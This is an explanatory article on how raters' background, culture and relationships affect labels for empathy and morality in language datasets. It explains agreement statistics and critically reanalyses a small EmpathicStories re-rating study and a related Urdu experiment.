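# How raters' background and culture shape labels for empathy, morality and other abstract judgements in language datasets

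## How texts are labelled and how agreement is measured

A labelled dataset is a collection of texts that people have labelled with a category, such as "hateful", or a score on a scale. These people are called raters, though many papers call them annotators or coders. Researchers use labelled datasets to train and test language models. Some labels are concrete categories, such as the main event of a story, which raters can mostly identify from what the text says happened. Others are abstract judgements that require interpretation beyond the stated facts, such as whether two narrators would empathise with each other, what the moral of a story is, or whether somebody behaved badly. Raters often disagree on abstract judgements, and researchers have traced part of the disagreement to rater background, which means a rater's language, country, upbringing, demographic traits and values. It is hard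 to say how large that part is without knowing how the texts were labelled and what an agreement score measures.

### From texts to a gold label

In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) wanted a model that could recognise empathy in replies to people in distress. They used 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from the support network TalkLife and from mental health forums on Reddit. The instructions named three ways of showing empathy: expressing an emotion, stating an understanding of the other person's feelings, and asking about feelings the post left out. Raters scored each as absent, weak or strong. In reply to someone about to have an anxiety attack, "Everything will be fine" is a weak emotional reaction and "I feel really sad for you" is a strong one. A reply that only advises the person to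 talk to friends is scored as showing no empathy.

Eight freelancers did the rating, after phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. Sharma and colleagues then trained a model on the labels, and it matched the raters about 80% of the time. They ran the model on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges and concluded that most supporters do not grow more empathic with time, though this conclusion depends on what the eight trained raters counted as empathy.

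When several raters label the same text, dataset makers usually combine their answers, by majority vote or averaging, into a gold label, the single label treated as correct. For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the narrator opens the door to a salesperson, says "Sorry, not interested" and shuts it before the visitor can speak. A friend thinks this was rude. All seven forum members who voted blamed the salesperson, so the gold label is that the other party was wrong.

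A vote of four to three produces the same gold label as a unanimous vote. Lourie and colleagues therefore keep the vote counts beside the label and recommend training models to predict the full distribution of votes. If a dataset contains only gold labels, its users can't tell whether the raters were unanimous or split, and a model that predicts the label chosen by three of the seven raters is marked wrong.

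### Three kinds of "moral" and three kinds of "empathy"

The Scruples label is a verdict on an act, which is only one meaning of "moral" in these datasets. A verdict can also be comparative, as when Lourie and colleagues had raters choose the less ethical of two actions. All five raters who compared hushing a toddler's family in a library with putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs chose the hushing as less ethical.

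A story moral is the lesson a reader draws from a story. One reader of the salesperson anecdote might learn that a quick refusal saves everybody time, and another that courtesy takes little effort. In *Story Morals*, Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the word this way, for the values and lessons that stories convey. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) starts from the observation that readers may draw different lessons from the same story, and drops the search for a single correct one.

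A moral concern, by contrast, is a value that someone in the text appeals to. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), raters marked phrases and sorted them using moral foundations, a psychological scheme that divides moral concerns into types such as care, fairness and loyalty. The friend's complaint about rudeness might count as an appeal to care, whether or not the friend was right. Raters can't rely on moral words alone, because the same words also appear in neutral reports where nobody is trying to persuade anyone.

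Two readers can thus agree that the salesperson was in the wrong and that the friend appealed to care, yet draw different morals from the story. High agreement on verdicts or moral concerns is not evidence that raters agree on a story's moral.

"Empathy" also has more than one meaning as a label. One kind of label records what a reader felt. For *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories* (2018), Buechel, Buffone and colleagues had 403 people read five news articles each. After each article, the readers rated on seven-point scales how well six words, such as "warm", "tender" and "moved", described their state, then wrote a message about the article as if to friends. The average of the six ratings became the gold label for that message. Only the writer of each message rated it, so agreement between raters cannot be measured. Buechel and colleagues instead checked whether each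 person's answers to the six items were consistent, and found a correlation of 0.88 between random halves of the items. *HEART-felt Narratives* (2024) also measured felt empathy, with 2,624 participants, but gave each personal story to at least three readers, so their ratings can be compared.

The labels of Sharma and colleagues record the empathy that a reply shows, which may be more than the supporter feels. Sharma and colleagues also note that the person who asked for help may perceive a reply differently from the raters, and that they did not collect that person's view because of the ethical risks of asking.

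Empathic similarity is how much the narrators of two personal stories would empathise with each other. *Modeling Empathic Similarity in Personal Narratives* (2023) introduced this measure and EmpathicStories, a dataset of story pairs. Raters have to imagine how two strangers would respond to each other, which differs from judging a reply because a person can offer condolences for an experience without relating to it.

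In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) took 18 labelling tasks from nine English datasets about empathy or something close to it. They trained a model on one task, then on another, and checked whether the earlier training had helped. Dataset size and text similarity predicted the benefit less well than how detailed the definition of empathy was and how directly the labels followed from it. A finding about one kind of empathy label may therefore not hold for another, even when both papers use the same word.

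### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement, or raw agreement, is the share of texts to which two raters give the same label. It is simple to understand but can mislead, because raters sometimes agree by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two raters who choose labels at random will agree, on average, on half the texts if there are two labels and a third if there are three.

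Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It applies to two raters who choose among categories:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get chance agreement, one multiplies the shares of texts that the two raters put in each category and adds up the products over all categories. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when the raters agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

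Suppose two raters answer yes or no to 100 texts and give the same answer on 80. The table shows kappa for two cases with this level of agreement.

| How often each rater says yes | Both yes | Both no | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 |
| 90 times | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | −0.02 / 0.18 ≈ −0.11 |

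Raw agreement is 80 texts in both rows. But when each rater says yes 90 times, two people answering at random in those proportions would be expected to agree on 82 texts, so 80 is slightly below chance. A very common or very rare label can therefore have a low kappa despite high raw agreement.

Researchers disagree about whether kappa is at fault when it is low despite high raw agreement. In *The Kappa Statistic*, Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) give two tables with 90% raw agreement. Kappa is 0.80 when the two labels are equally common and just below zero when one label dominates. They would like to conclude that the raters agree substantially in both cases, and suggest reporting kappa alongside a figure that ignores how common each label is (twice the raw agreement, minus one). Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified. If nearly every text is a yes, a rater who says yes without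 reading will agree with almost everybody, so the test is whether raters identify the same rare cases. In the lower row of the table, each rater said no ten times, but never about the same text. Artstein and Poesio's argument is stronger for labels like strong empathy, which may be rare and is what researchers are looking for, but it is still sensible to look at both numbers.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

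α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between labels that raters gave to the same text. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two labels in the whole pool, whichever texts they came from. For categories, the difference is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they do not. For numerical scales, researchers usually square the difference, so the disagreement between a 1 and a 4 counts nine times as much as the disagreement between a 1 and a 2. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, which makes it popular for large projects where no rater labels every text.

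*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, is nearly right to treat alpha as equivalent to kappa when two raters choose among categories and no labels are missing. Artstein and Poesio show that alpha pools all the labels, while kappa accounts for how often each rater uses each label, so the two are close only when the raters use each label at similar rates. In the example with 40 double yeses and 40 double noes, alpha and kappa are both 0.60. If all 20 disagreements ran the same way, so that one rater said yes 60 times and the other 40, alpha would stay at 0.60 and kappa would rise to 0.62.

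Pearson correlation, used for scores on a scale, is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and ranges from −1 for a perfect falling line, through 0 for no linear relation, to 1 for a perfect rising line. Researchers use it to compare raters with each other and a model's scores with the gold labels. The best model of Buechel and colleagues, for example, reached 0.40 for empathy. James warns that two raters can correlate perfectly and still differ systematically. If one rater scores three stories 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1, percent agreement is zero, and alpha, with squared gaps, is about 0.55. So two papers may give very different figures for the same raters if one reports correlation and the other reports alpha.

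Convention determines what counts as a good agreement score. Many computational linguists have followed a rule from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in social science, under which values above 0.8 are reliable and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio call choosing a threshold "little more than a black art". Sharma and colleagues reported an average kappa of 0.69 between pairs of their raters. This falls in the tentative range but is higher than the values of around 0.60 they cite for empathy in face-to-face therapy.

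High agreement does not make labels correct. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. This matters especially for abstract judgements, where raters may agree closely because they grew up in the same place. Their agreement score does not show whether raters elsewhere would have answered differently.

### Asking for opinions or asking for a rule

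Agreement also depends on what the instructions ask for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive labelling invites raters' own views, much as a survey does. Prescriptive labelling asks raters to set their views aside and apply one rule written by the dataset's makers. Researchers need descriptive labels to study how people differ, while a company needs prescriptive ones to enforce a content policy.

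Röttger and colleagues tested how instructions affect agreement on hate speech labels. They randomly split 60 raters in the United Kingdom into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. A second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. Raw agreement was 74%, 94% and 73%, respectively.

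Raters in the control group had a one-sentence definition to apply, but they agreed no better than raters who were giving their opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. The definition seems to have left so many gaps that raters filled them with their own views. Röttger and colleagues had picked only posts on which an earlier set of three raters had split two to one, so the absolute level of agreement was probably lower than it would have been for a random sample.

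Disagreement in a prescriptive dataset means that either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear and need rewriting. In a descriptive dataset, disagreement may be what the researchers want to record, or it may be an error, and the labels alone do not show which. An agreement score for descriptive labels measures at best how subjective the task is, and is little help in judging the quality of the annotation. Merging descriptive labels into a single gold label defeats their purpose because it removes the minority view.

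A labelling rule expresses a belief that somebody chose. High agreement under the rule shows that raters could apply it, but not whether they or anyone else share that belief. Many datasets fall between the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. Of eleven abusive-language datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, two did not clearly fit either. Sharma and colleagues' trained raters, discussed above, were close to the prescriptive end, while the Scruples voters and the news readers gave their own reactions.

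### Why raters disagree

Error is the most ordinary reason raters disagree. They misread, tire, or hurry because they are paid by the item. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time. A rater's background doesn't change between one answer and the next, so it can't explain this inconsistency. Some of the disagreement between raters from two countries would therefore also appear between raters from the same country, and a study has to allow for it before attributing the rest to culture.

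Ambiguous texts are another source of disagreement. A short post with no context may support two readings, and careful raters will split between them however good the instructions are. Raters also disagree when the text is clear but the concept is vague, because they have different ideas of what the label means. This happens even among specialists. When two members of Lahnala's team scored the 18 empathy tasks, they agreed well on how detailed each definition was, but less well on how far each setting lent itself to empathy, a criterion they had defined less firmly. The two sources overlap, since a text can be clear under one question and ambiguous under another.

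Raters who judge a text the same way can appear to disagree because they use the rating scale differently. A response style is a habit of using a scale, such as avoiding low scores, that does not depend on what is being rated. A rater who scores every story one point higher than a colleague may differ only in response style. Xu and Jurgens report that raters tend to disagree more on finer scales than on yes-or-no questions. If response styles differ between countries, a comparison of average scores could show a cultural difference in empathy when people differ only in how they use the scale.

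The remaining cause is a real difference of view, where raters understand the text and the question, use the scale in the same way, and still judge differently. Xu and Jurgens cite work on offensive language which found that this subjectivity was a bigger cause of disagreement than sloppy work, ambiguity and missing information. It also overlaps with the other causes, because raters can draw on their own experience to interpret an ambiguous text. Any of these causes could produce an alpha of 0.2. Telling them apart requires further evidence, such as the same rater's answers on a second occasion, or enough raters from each group to see whether differences between groups are larger than differences within them.

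## Story pairs rated by sisters, friends and colleagues

In a small experiment that reused story pairs from the EmpathicStories dataset, two sisters agreed on empathic similarity far more closely than other raters did. This suggests that people who grew up together may interpret stories similarly.

### The EmpathicStories labels

*Modeling Empathic Similarity in Personal Narratives* describes a dataset built from 1,568 personal stories in English. About a third came from Reddit. Most of the rest came from a collection of diary-like stories by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and from transcripts of people talking about their lives and careers. Crowdworkers then wrote a short description of each story's main event, the narrator's emotional reaction and the moral.

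The makers chose 2,000 pairs from these stories. Because two stories picked at random usually have little in common, they favoured pairs that a model scored as similar in meaning. Two crowdworkers rated each chosen pair. They first studied six examples and wrote down whether and why the two narrators would empathise with each other. Then they gave separate scores from 1 to 4 for the similarity of the events, the emotions and the morals, and for empathic similarity overall. For example, a story about loneliness in a small town and one about feeling isolated in a new job should score higher on empathy than on events. The average of the two workers' scores became the gold label.

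The workers read ChatGPT summaries instead of the full stories, because people in early tests had struggled to read two long texts and imagine both narrators' states of mind. The researchers compared the summaries with people's descriptions of the full stories. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the summaries scored 0.66 for events, 0.64 for emotions and 0.49 for morals. The summaries seem to have kept less of the moral than of the event, though a story is also less likely to state its moral outright.

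| Similarity of | Krippendorff's alpha | Reported percent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Emotions | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Morals | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Empathy | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The percentages look good and the alphas look poor, but the alphas are the safer guide because it is unclear what the percentages measure. The percentage for empathy cannot be the share of story pairs to which both workers gave the same score. *Can Machines Resonate with Humans?* (Manzoor, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists how many story pairs have each average empathy score. For 915 of the 2,000 pairs, the average ends in a half, such as 2.5, which can only happen if the two workers gave different scores. They therefore gave the same score at most 54% of the time. Counting near misses as agreement does not explain the percentage either, because the makers report that only 73% of ratings were within one point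 of each other.

Even 73% shows less agreement than it seems to, because two people choosing scores uniformly at random on a four-point scale would be within a point of each other 62.5% of the time.

The makers defend their agreement scores as in line with earlier work on similarly difficult tasks, but they cite alphas of 0.29 to 0.34 for that work, and all four of their own are below 0.29. Their better argument is that they chose the descriptive approach of Röttger and colleagues, so they did not expect all raters to agree. With only two raters per story pair, though, it is impossible to distinguish a difference of view from a careless answer.

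The labels carry some information. The researchers trained a model on them and asked 150 people to write a personal story. Each person then read two stories from the collection, one picked as a match by the trained model and one by a general text-similarity model. Participants empathised more with the trained model's choice, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two models also differed in design, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

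### Ten story pairs and eight raters

Manzoor and colleagues tried to predict the empathy scores more accurately, made only modest progress, and began to doubt the labels. They randomly selected ten story pairs from the development set, which contained 100 pairs that the dataset's makers had reserved for tuning models. They then asked eight people to rate the ten pairs again.

The eight raters were between 20 and 35 years old and proficient in English, but none was a native speaker or had grown up in a Western culture. Some had degrees in psychology, and others were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers in language technology. Two were Chinese friends, a man and a woman, two were sisters from Pakistan, and four were colleagues. The sisters and the colleagues spoke Urdu as their first language. All eight had training beforehand on the scale and on the differences between event, emotion,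 moral and empathy. Even the event score requires some abstraction. In the guidelines' example, one person starting a new job and another moving to a new city are in similar situations because both face a new environment.

The raters scored each story pair from 1 to 4, first using summaries and then using the full stories. Manzoor and colleagues added the full stories because the summaries left out changes of mood, inner thoughts and details about other characters, which might all affect empathy. In a third round, the raters labelled the events and emotions in the full stories as very similar, moderately similar or not similar.

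Manzoor and colleagues calculated agreement for each pair of raters and averaged the results. The eight raters form 28 pairs: one of sisters, one of friends, six of colleagues, and 20 of people from different groups. The paper gives no separate figure for those 20, but removing the other eight pairs from the overall average gives one. The table shows Pearson correlations, with this calculated figure in the last two rows.

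| Raters | Text | Event | Emotion | Moral | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Summary | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| All eight | Full story | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Sisters | Summary | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Sisters | Full story | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Friends | Summary | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Friends | Full story | 0.85 | 0.31 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| Colleagues | Summary | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
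| Colleagues | Full story | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| From different groups | Summary | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| From different groups | Full story | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Training and education did not clearly improve agreement. The eight raters' average alpha for empathy on the summaries was 0.11, the same as the crowdworkers' alpha for the development set. The eight agreed more than the crowdworkers on events (0.35 against 0.25), slightly more on morals (0.17 against 0.14) and less on emotions (0.06 against 0.15). Ten story pairs are too few to draw firm conclusions from these differences, but the results give no sign that the crowdworkers' low agreement came mainly from carelessness.

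### Does the table support the paper's conclusions?

Manzoor and colleagues conclude that raters agree most on events, then emotions, then empathy, and least on morals. They take this as evidence that concrete aspects are easier to agree on than abstract ones. The table supports ranking events first. Events have the highest correlation in every group on the summaries, and in every group except the sisters on the full stories. The sisters' correlations for events and emotions on the full stories are almost equal.

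The rest of the ranking is wrong. On the summaries, the eight raters agreed least about emotions on each of the paper's four agreement measures. On the full stories, the lowest correlation is for empathy, and morals are never last in either set. The data therefore separate events from the other three categories, but don't group emotion with events as concrete. The crowdworkers' alphas are better evidence for a gradual decline, because they fall in the order event, emotion, moral, empathy and come from 2,000 story pairs.

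The paper also recommends giving raters the full stories, because this yields higher correlations. Across all eight raters, the correlation rose by 0.02 for both events and emotions, but fell from 0.19 to 0.11 for morals and from 0.19 to about zero for empathy. Agreement on empathy fell in every group, and agreement on morals fell in every group except the colleagues.

Raters may have agreed more on the summaries because ChatGPT had already selected which feelings and details to include, leaving them less to interpret. If so, summaries raise agreement by removing material on which readers differ, and a dataset built on them overstates how much people would agree about the stories themselves. The lower figure for the full stories may more accurately reflect how readers respond to real stories.

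The paper concludes that closer raters agree more, particularly on subtle aspects. The sisters' ratings fit this well. The friends' ratings fit it for events and emotions, but on the summaries the friends agreed no better on morals and slightly worse on empathy than raters from different groups. The colleagues agreed less than raters from different groups on all four aspects of the summaries. On the full stories, the colleagues' ratings correlated more strongly than the friends' for both morals and empathy, which is the opposite of what the conclusion implies. Almost all the support for a link between closeness and agreement on abstract judgements therefore comes from the two sisters.

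The paper contradicts itself on culture. Its abstract describes the subjectivity of empathy ratings as independent of cultural background, but its analysis says that culture and individual background significantly influence how people label stories. The two claims can be partly reconciled, since disagreement may persist within a culture, as it did when Urdu speakers rated stories in Urdu, and culture may still shift the labels. But the English experiment can't establish either claim, because it has only two Chinese raters, who are also the only friends. Sharing a language was evidently not enough to produce agreement in this sample. The four colleagues shared a first language and a workplace but agreed less on the summaries than raters from different groups did, even though 12 of the 20 cross-group pairs joined a Chinese speaker with an Urdu speaker.

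The sisters' level of agreement also depends on the measure. For emotions in the summaries, their correlation is 0.73 but their alpha is 0.48, which suggests they ordered the story pairs similarly but one gave higher scores or used a wider range. For empathy, correlation and alpha are both 0.77, but Cohen's kappa, which Manzoor and colleagues computed after turning the scores into categories, is 0.41. By all these measures, the sisters agreed more about the summaries than the other groups did.

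### How little ten story pairs can establish

A correlation from ten story pairs could easily have come out differently with ten others. A standard approximation, Fisher's transformation, shows by how much. It converts the correlation *r* to a scale on which the sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For the sisters' empathy ratings on the summaries, the Fisher transformation converts r = 0.77 to z = 1.02. With n = 10 story pairs, the standard error is 1 / √(10 − 3) = 0.38, so the 95% interval for z is 1.02 ± 1.96 × 0.38, or 0.28 to 1.76. This converts back to correlations of 0.27 to 0.94. The same steps give an interval of −0.53 to 0.71 for the friends' correlation of 0.15.

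The sisters' true agreement could therefore be modest and the friends' high. A test of the gap between 0.77 and 0.15, treating the two correlations as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The gaps for events, emotions and morals on the summaries are smaller. All four gaps are in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence, because the same people rated the same stories and a rater who finds two narrators alike in one respect will often find them alike in others. On the full stories, the interval for the sisters' 0.50 on empathy includes zero (−0.18 to 0.86).

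| Raters, empathy on summaries | Correlation | 95% interval with 10 story pairs | With 100, for the same correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sisters | 0.77 | 0.27 to 0.94 | 0.68 to 0.84 |
| Friends | 0.15 | −0.53 to 0.71 | −0.05 to 0.33 |

It also matters whether the researchers singled out the sisters before or after seeing the results. Suppose that all 28 rater pairs had the same true correlation on empathy, 0.19. With only ten story pairs, the highest of the 28 measured correlations would still be expected to reach about 0.74 by chance. (This treats the rater pairs as independent, which is not quite true, since each rater belongs to seven of them.) A correlation of at least 0.77 would be fairly surprising for a pair named in advance, with a probability of between 1 and 2%, but ordinary for the highest of 28. Manzoor and colleagues present the effect of relationships as an interesting observation,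 and nothing in their account suggests that they set out to test it.

The third round of ratings shows how unstable the figures are. The paper's table has two further columns for events and emotions, which its caption describes as the summary and full story combined. These are probably the three-class ratings, which otherwise have no column. The friends' correlation on events in these columns is −0.30, compared with 0.74 on the summaries and 0.85 on the full stories. If this reading is right, two people who had ordered the same stories very similarly later disagreed more than chance would predict when they had three classes to choose from.

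More story pairs would narrow the intervals in the table above, but they would only show more precisely how well these particular people agree. The data include one pair of sisters, and researchers need many pairs to learn about sisters in general.

### What else the sisters have in common

If the sisters do agree more than the other pairs, their closeness may not be the reason, because they also have the same parents, sex, first language and country. *Sisterhood predicts similar neural processing of a film* (Bacha-Trams, Yorulmaz and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on siblings and adds religion, social status, values, schooling and early memories to what sisters usually share. The friends are a man and a woman from different families. The two pairs therefore differ in whether their members share a family, sex, language and country, as well as in their type of relationship. Because these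 possible causes vary together, which is called confounding, the data cannot show which of them matters.

A shared response style is unlikely to explain the raters' agreement. Pearson correlation ignores how high a rater scores overall, so two raters who both tend to score high will reach 0.77 only if they also tend to give their higher and lower scores to the same story pairs.

Some raters may also agree closely for reasons unrelated to kinship. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five raters looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Different combinations of them labelled different batches of text using the same guidelines, and their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.22 to 0.75. The paper attributes most of this range to who was in the team and little to the texts. The range is about as wide as the gap between the sisters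 and the rest, although the paper reports no family ties among its raters.

Experience of the task can have a similar effect. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) added a new rater to two who had worked on earlier rounds. The new rater's chance-corrected agreement with them on whether a text contained stigma was only 0.08 and 0.11. People who label texts together learn to apply the category in the same way, and an outsider might mistake their agreement for a similarity in how they think. Shared experience is less likely to explain the sisters' scores, since all eight raters had the same training, but any study of colleagues or friends would need to rule it out.

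### Later studies of people who know each other

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with more families. In the closest later study, Bacha-Trams and colleagues recruited ten trios of women in Finland, each made up of two sisters and a friend of one sister who was only an acquaintance of the other. The women watched a 24-minute version of a film in which a girl refuses to donate a kidney to her dying sister. The researchers scanned the women's brains as they watched and measured how closely activity rose and fell together in each pair of viewers. Activity was most similar between sisters, less similar between friends and least similar between acquaintances.

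The women later rewatched the film and moved a cursor to show, in separate viewings, how pleasant or unpleasant they felt and how strongly they were aroused. Their relationship made no significant difference to how closely these ratings agreed (p = 0.74 for pleasantness and 0.31 for arousal), so sisters did not clearly agree more than acquaintances in the part of the study that most resembles labelling. With about ten pairs of each kind, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The women were also reporting their own feelings, whereas the raters of EmpathicStories judged how two strangers would respond to each other. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people whose brains respond alike will also give similar ratings.

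Much larger samples exist for twins, but the twins rated pictures rather than stories. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalysed data from more than 1,500 Australian twins who had rated how much they liked abstract images, scenes and faces. They correlated the ratings within each twin pair and within pairs of unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. The average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people.

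Fraternal twins are genetically as close as ordinary sisters and usually grow up in the same home, yet their agreement on pictures was only 0.06 higher than that of matched strangers. Manzoor and colleagues found that the sisters' correlation on empathy was 0.58 higher than that of raters from different groups. Taste in pictures may depend less on upbringing than judgements about empathy do, so the twin study does not prove that the sisters' result is a fluke. But a family effect about ten times as large would be surprising, and with a sample of ten story pairs, it is hard to believe without a replication.

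The evidence that relationships and ratings go together is better for friends who are not related. In *Neural Synchrony and Consumer Behavior*, Hu, Ma and Jin (2025) studied 175 people over time. According to Neuroscience News' *Friendship Synchronizes Brains*, participants rated products more like their friends did than like strangers did, and friends' ratings became more similar as they grew closer. This is at least evidence about ratings, though rating products is very different from judging the moral of a story.

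Friends may also resemble each other because similar people become friends. An earlier brain-scanning study, *Similar neural responses predict friendship*, found that friends had more similar neural responses to film clips than people further apart in the same social network, but it could not show whether the similarity or the friendship came first. In *Neural similarity predicts whether strangers become friends*, Shen, Hyon and colleagues (2025) therefore scanned 41 business students when almost none of them had met, then recorded their friendships two and eight months into the course.

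Students who were friends after eight months had responded more alike as strangers, in one brain region, than students three steps apart in the friendship network. This difference was no longer significant once Shen and colleagues controlled for similarities in gender, age, nationality and other traits. Even with those controls, pairs who grew closer between the second and eighth months had responded more alike as strangers, in many brain regions, than pairs who drifted apart. The pandemic prevented another scan planned for after two years, which might have shown whether friends also become more alike.

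Two friends who agree on empathy ratings may have agreed before they met. Choosing friends as raters could therefore raise agreement by selecting people with similar outlooks, even if friendship itself had no effect on their ratings. Sisters do not choose each other, but shared genes and upbringing could explain their agreement.

### A study that could separate the causes

The trios of Bacha-Trams and colleagues are a good starting point because the same woman appears in several comparisons. A study of story labels could recruit a woman, her sister, her close friend, and a stranger who matches the sister in sex, age, first language, home region and schooling. It would then compare the first woman's ratings with those of the other three. If she is careless or eccentric, she will agree less with all of them, but the differences between the three comparisons will still be informative.

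To separate the effect of closeness from that of family, the study would need both sisters who are close and sisters who are not. A questionnaire could measure how close they feel, and if closer sisters agree more, shared parents cannot fully explain their agreement. Including pairs of brothers and brother-sister pairs would show whether being the same sex matters. To test the effect of upbringing, researchers could compare friends who grew up in the same town with friends who met as adults. They would also have to recruit in more than one language community so that language no longer coincides with the type of relationship, as it did for the Chinese friends.

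Each rater should score every pair in the same set of at least 100 story pairs, and should do so alone, since two sisters who live together can easily compare answers. A few weeks later, each rater should score some of the pairs again. Bignardi and colleagues used such repeats to exclude people whose two sets of ratings correlated below 0.5. Repeats also help in interpreting the correlations between raters. If a rater's first and second scores for empathy correlate at only 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 with her sister is about as high as one can expect.

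To test whether friendship itself changes ratings, a study could recruit new students and have them rate the stories before they meet and again after a year, as Shen and colleagues had hoped to do with brain scans. If future friends already agree at the start, their similarity came before the friendship. If their agreement then rises more than that of classmates who did not become friends, the friendship, or what the friends have done together since, probably contributed.

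The main obstacle is the number of raters needed. In the twin study, the differences between types of pair ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a study needs just over 20 pairs of raters of each type at the upper end of that range and about 360 at the lower end.

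## Empathy and emotion rated in different languages and countries

All eight raters in the English re-rating were reading in a second language about people from a culture they had not grown up in. Manzoor and colleagues ran another experiment in Urdu, partly to remove this possible bias. The order of agreement reversed, with raters agreeing most on empathy and least on events. Other researchers have also found large differences in how people in different countries label emotion. But the raters' language, country and recruitment method often change together, so it is hard to tell which causes a difference.

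### Urdu stories rated by Urdu speakers

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, wrote the stories in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in the Latin alphabet, as many people write it online. The prompt asked for stories of 200 to 250 words inspired by Pakistani culture, on themes such as family, work, loneliness and trauma. GPT-4o wrote the stories in pairs and gave each pair an intended similarity score from 1 to 4. One pair has a story about a young woman who is nervous about leaving her mother to attend a seminar in Europe, and a story about a man whose coworkers throw him a farewell party when he retires. GPT-4o scored this pair 2 because both stories show a happy change, but at different stages of life.

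Four native Urdu speakers learned the task in English, then scored 300 such pairs on events, emotions and empathy, from 1 to 4 in half-point steps. Manzoor and colleagues dropped morals as too ambiguous, so the experiment cannot show whether agreement on story morals changes with language.

| Raters and stories | Measure | Event | Emotion | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Urdu speakers, 300 Urdu pairs | Pearson correlation | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
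| Four Urdu speakers, 300 Urdu pairs | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Four Urdu-speaking colleagues, ten English pairs (full stories) | Pearson correlation | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Crowdworkers, 2,000 English pairs (summaries) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

These figures are much more precise than those from ten story pairs. For two raters whose correlation is 0.42, the 95% interval is 0.32 to 0.51 with 300 story pairs, compared with −0.28 to 0.83 with ten. The order of the three scores is still uncertain, because the gap between 0.31 and 0.42 would have a p-value of about 0.11 for a single pair of raters. Averaging over all six pairs of raters makes the gap more reliable, but those pairs come from only four people. The comparison with English is clearer, with higher agreement on emotion and empathy and similar or slightly lower agreement on events.

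One explanation is that the raters knew the language and the setting well. The Urdu-speaking colleagues in the English experiment agreed about as well on events as these four raters did, but not at all on emotion or empathy. Perhaps people can follow events in a second language but miss some of the feeling. Closeness between the raters may also have contributed, but Manzoor and colleagues do not report whether or how the four Urdu raters knew each other.

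Another possible explanation is the stories themselves. The prompt for GPT-4o specified "deep emotion and empathy" and pairs with different levels of thematic and emotional connection, but not specifically pairs with different levels of similarity in events. Correlations rise when the items differ more from each other, even if the raters are no more consistent. In the English experiment, the correlation for empathy on the summaries was 0.19. With rating errors of the same size, it would rise to 0.42 if the pairs' true empathic similarity varied about 1.75 times as widely. GPT-4o's stories may also state feelings more openly than stories people write about their own lives. This explanation does not involve culture, and it fits the order of the scores better than the first, because being comfortable in a language should also help raters judge events.

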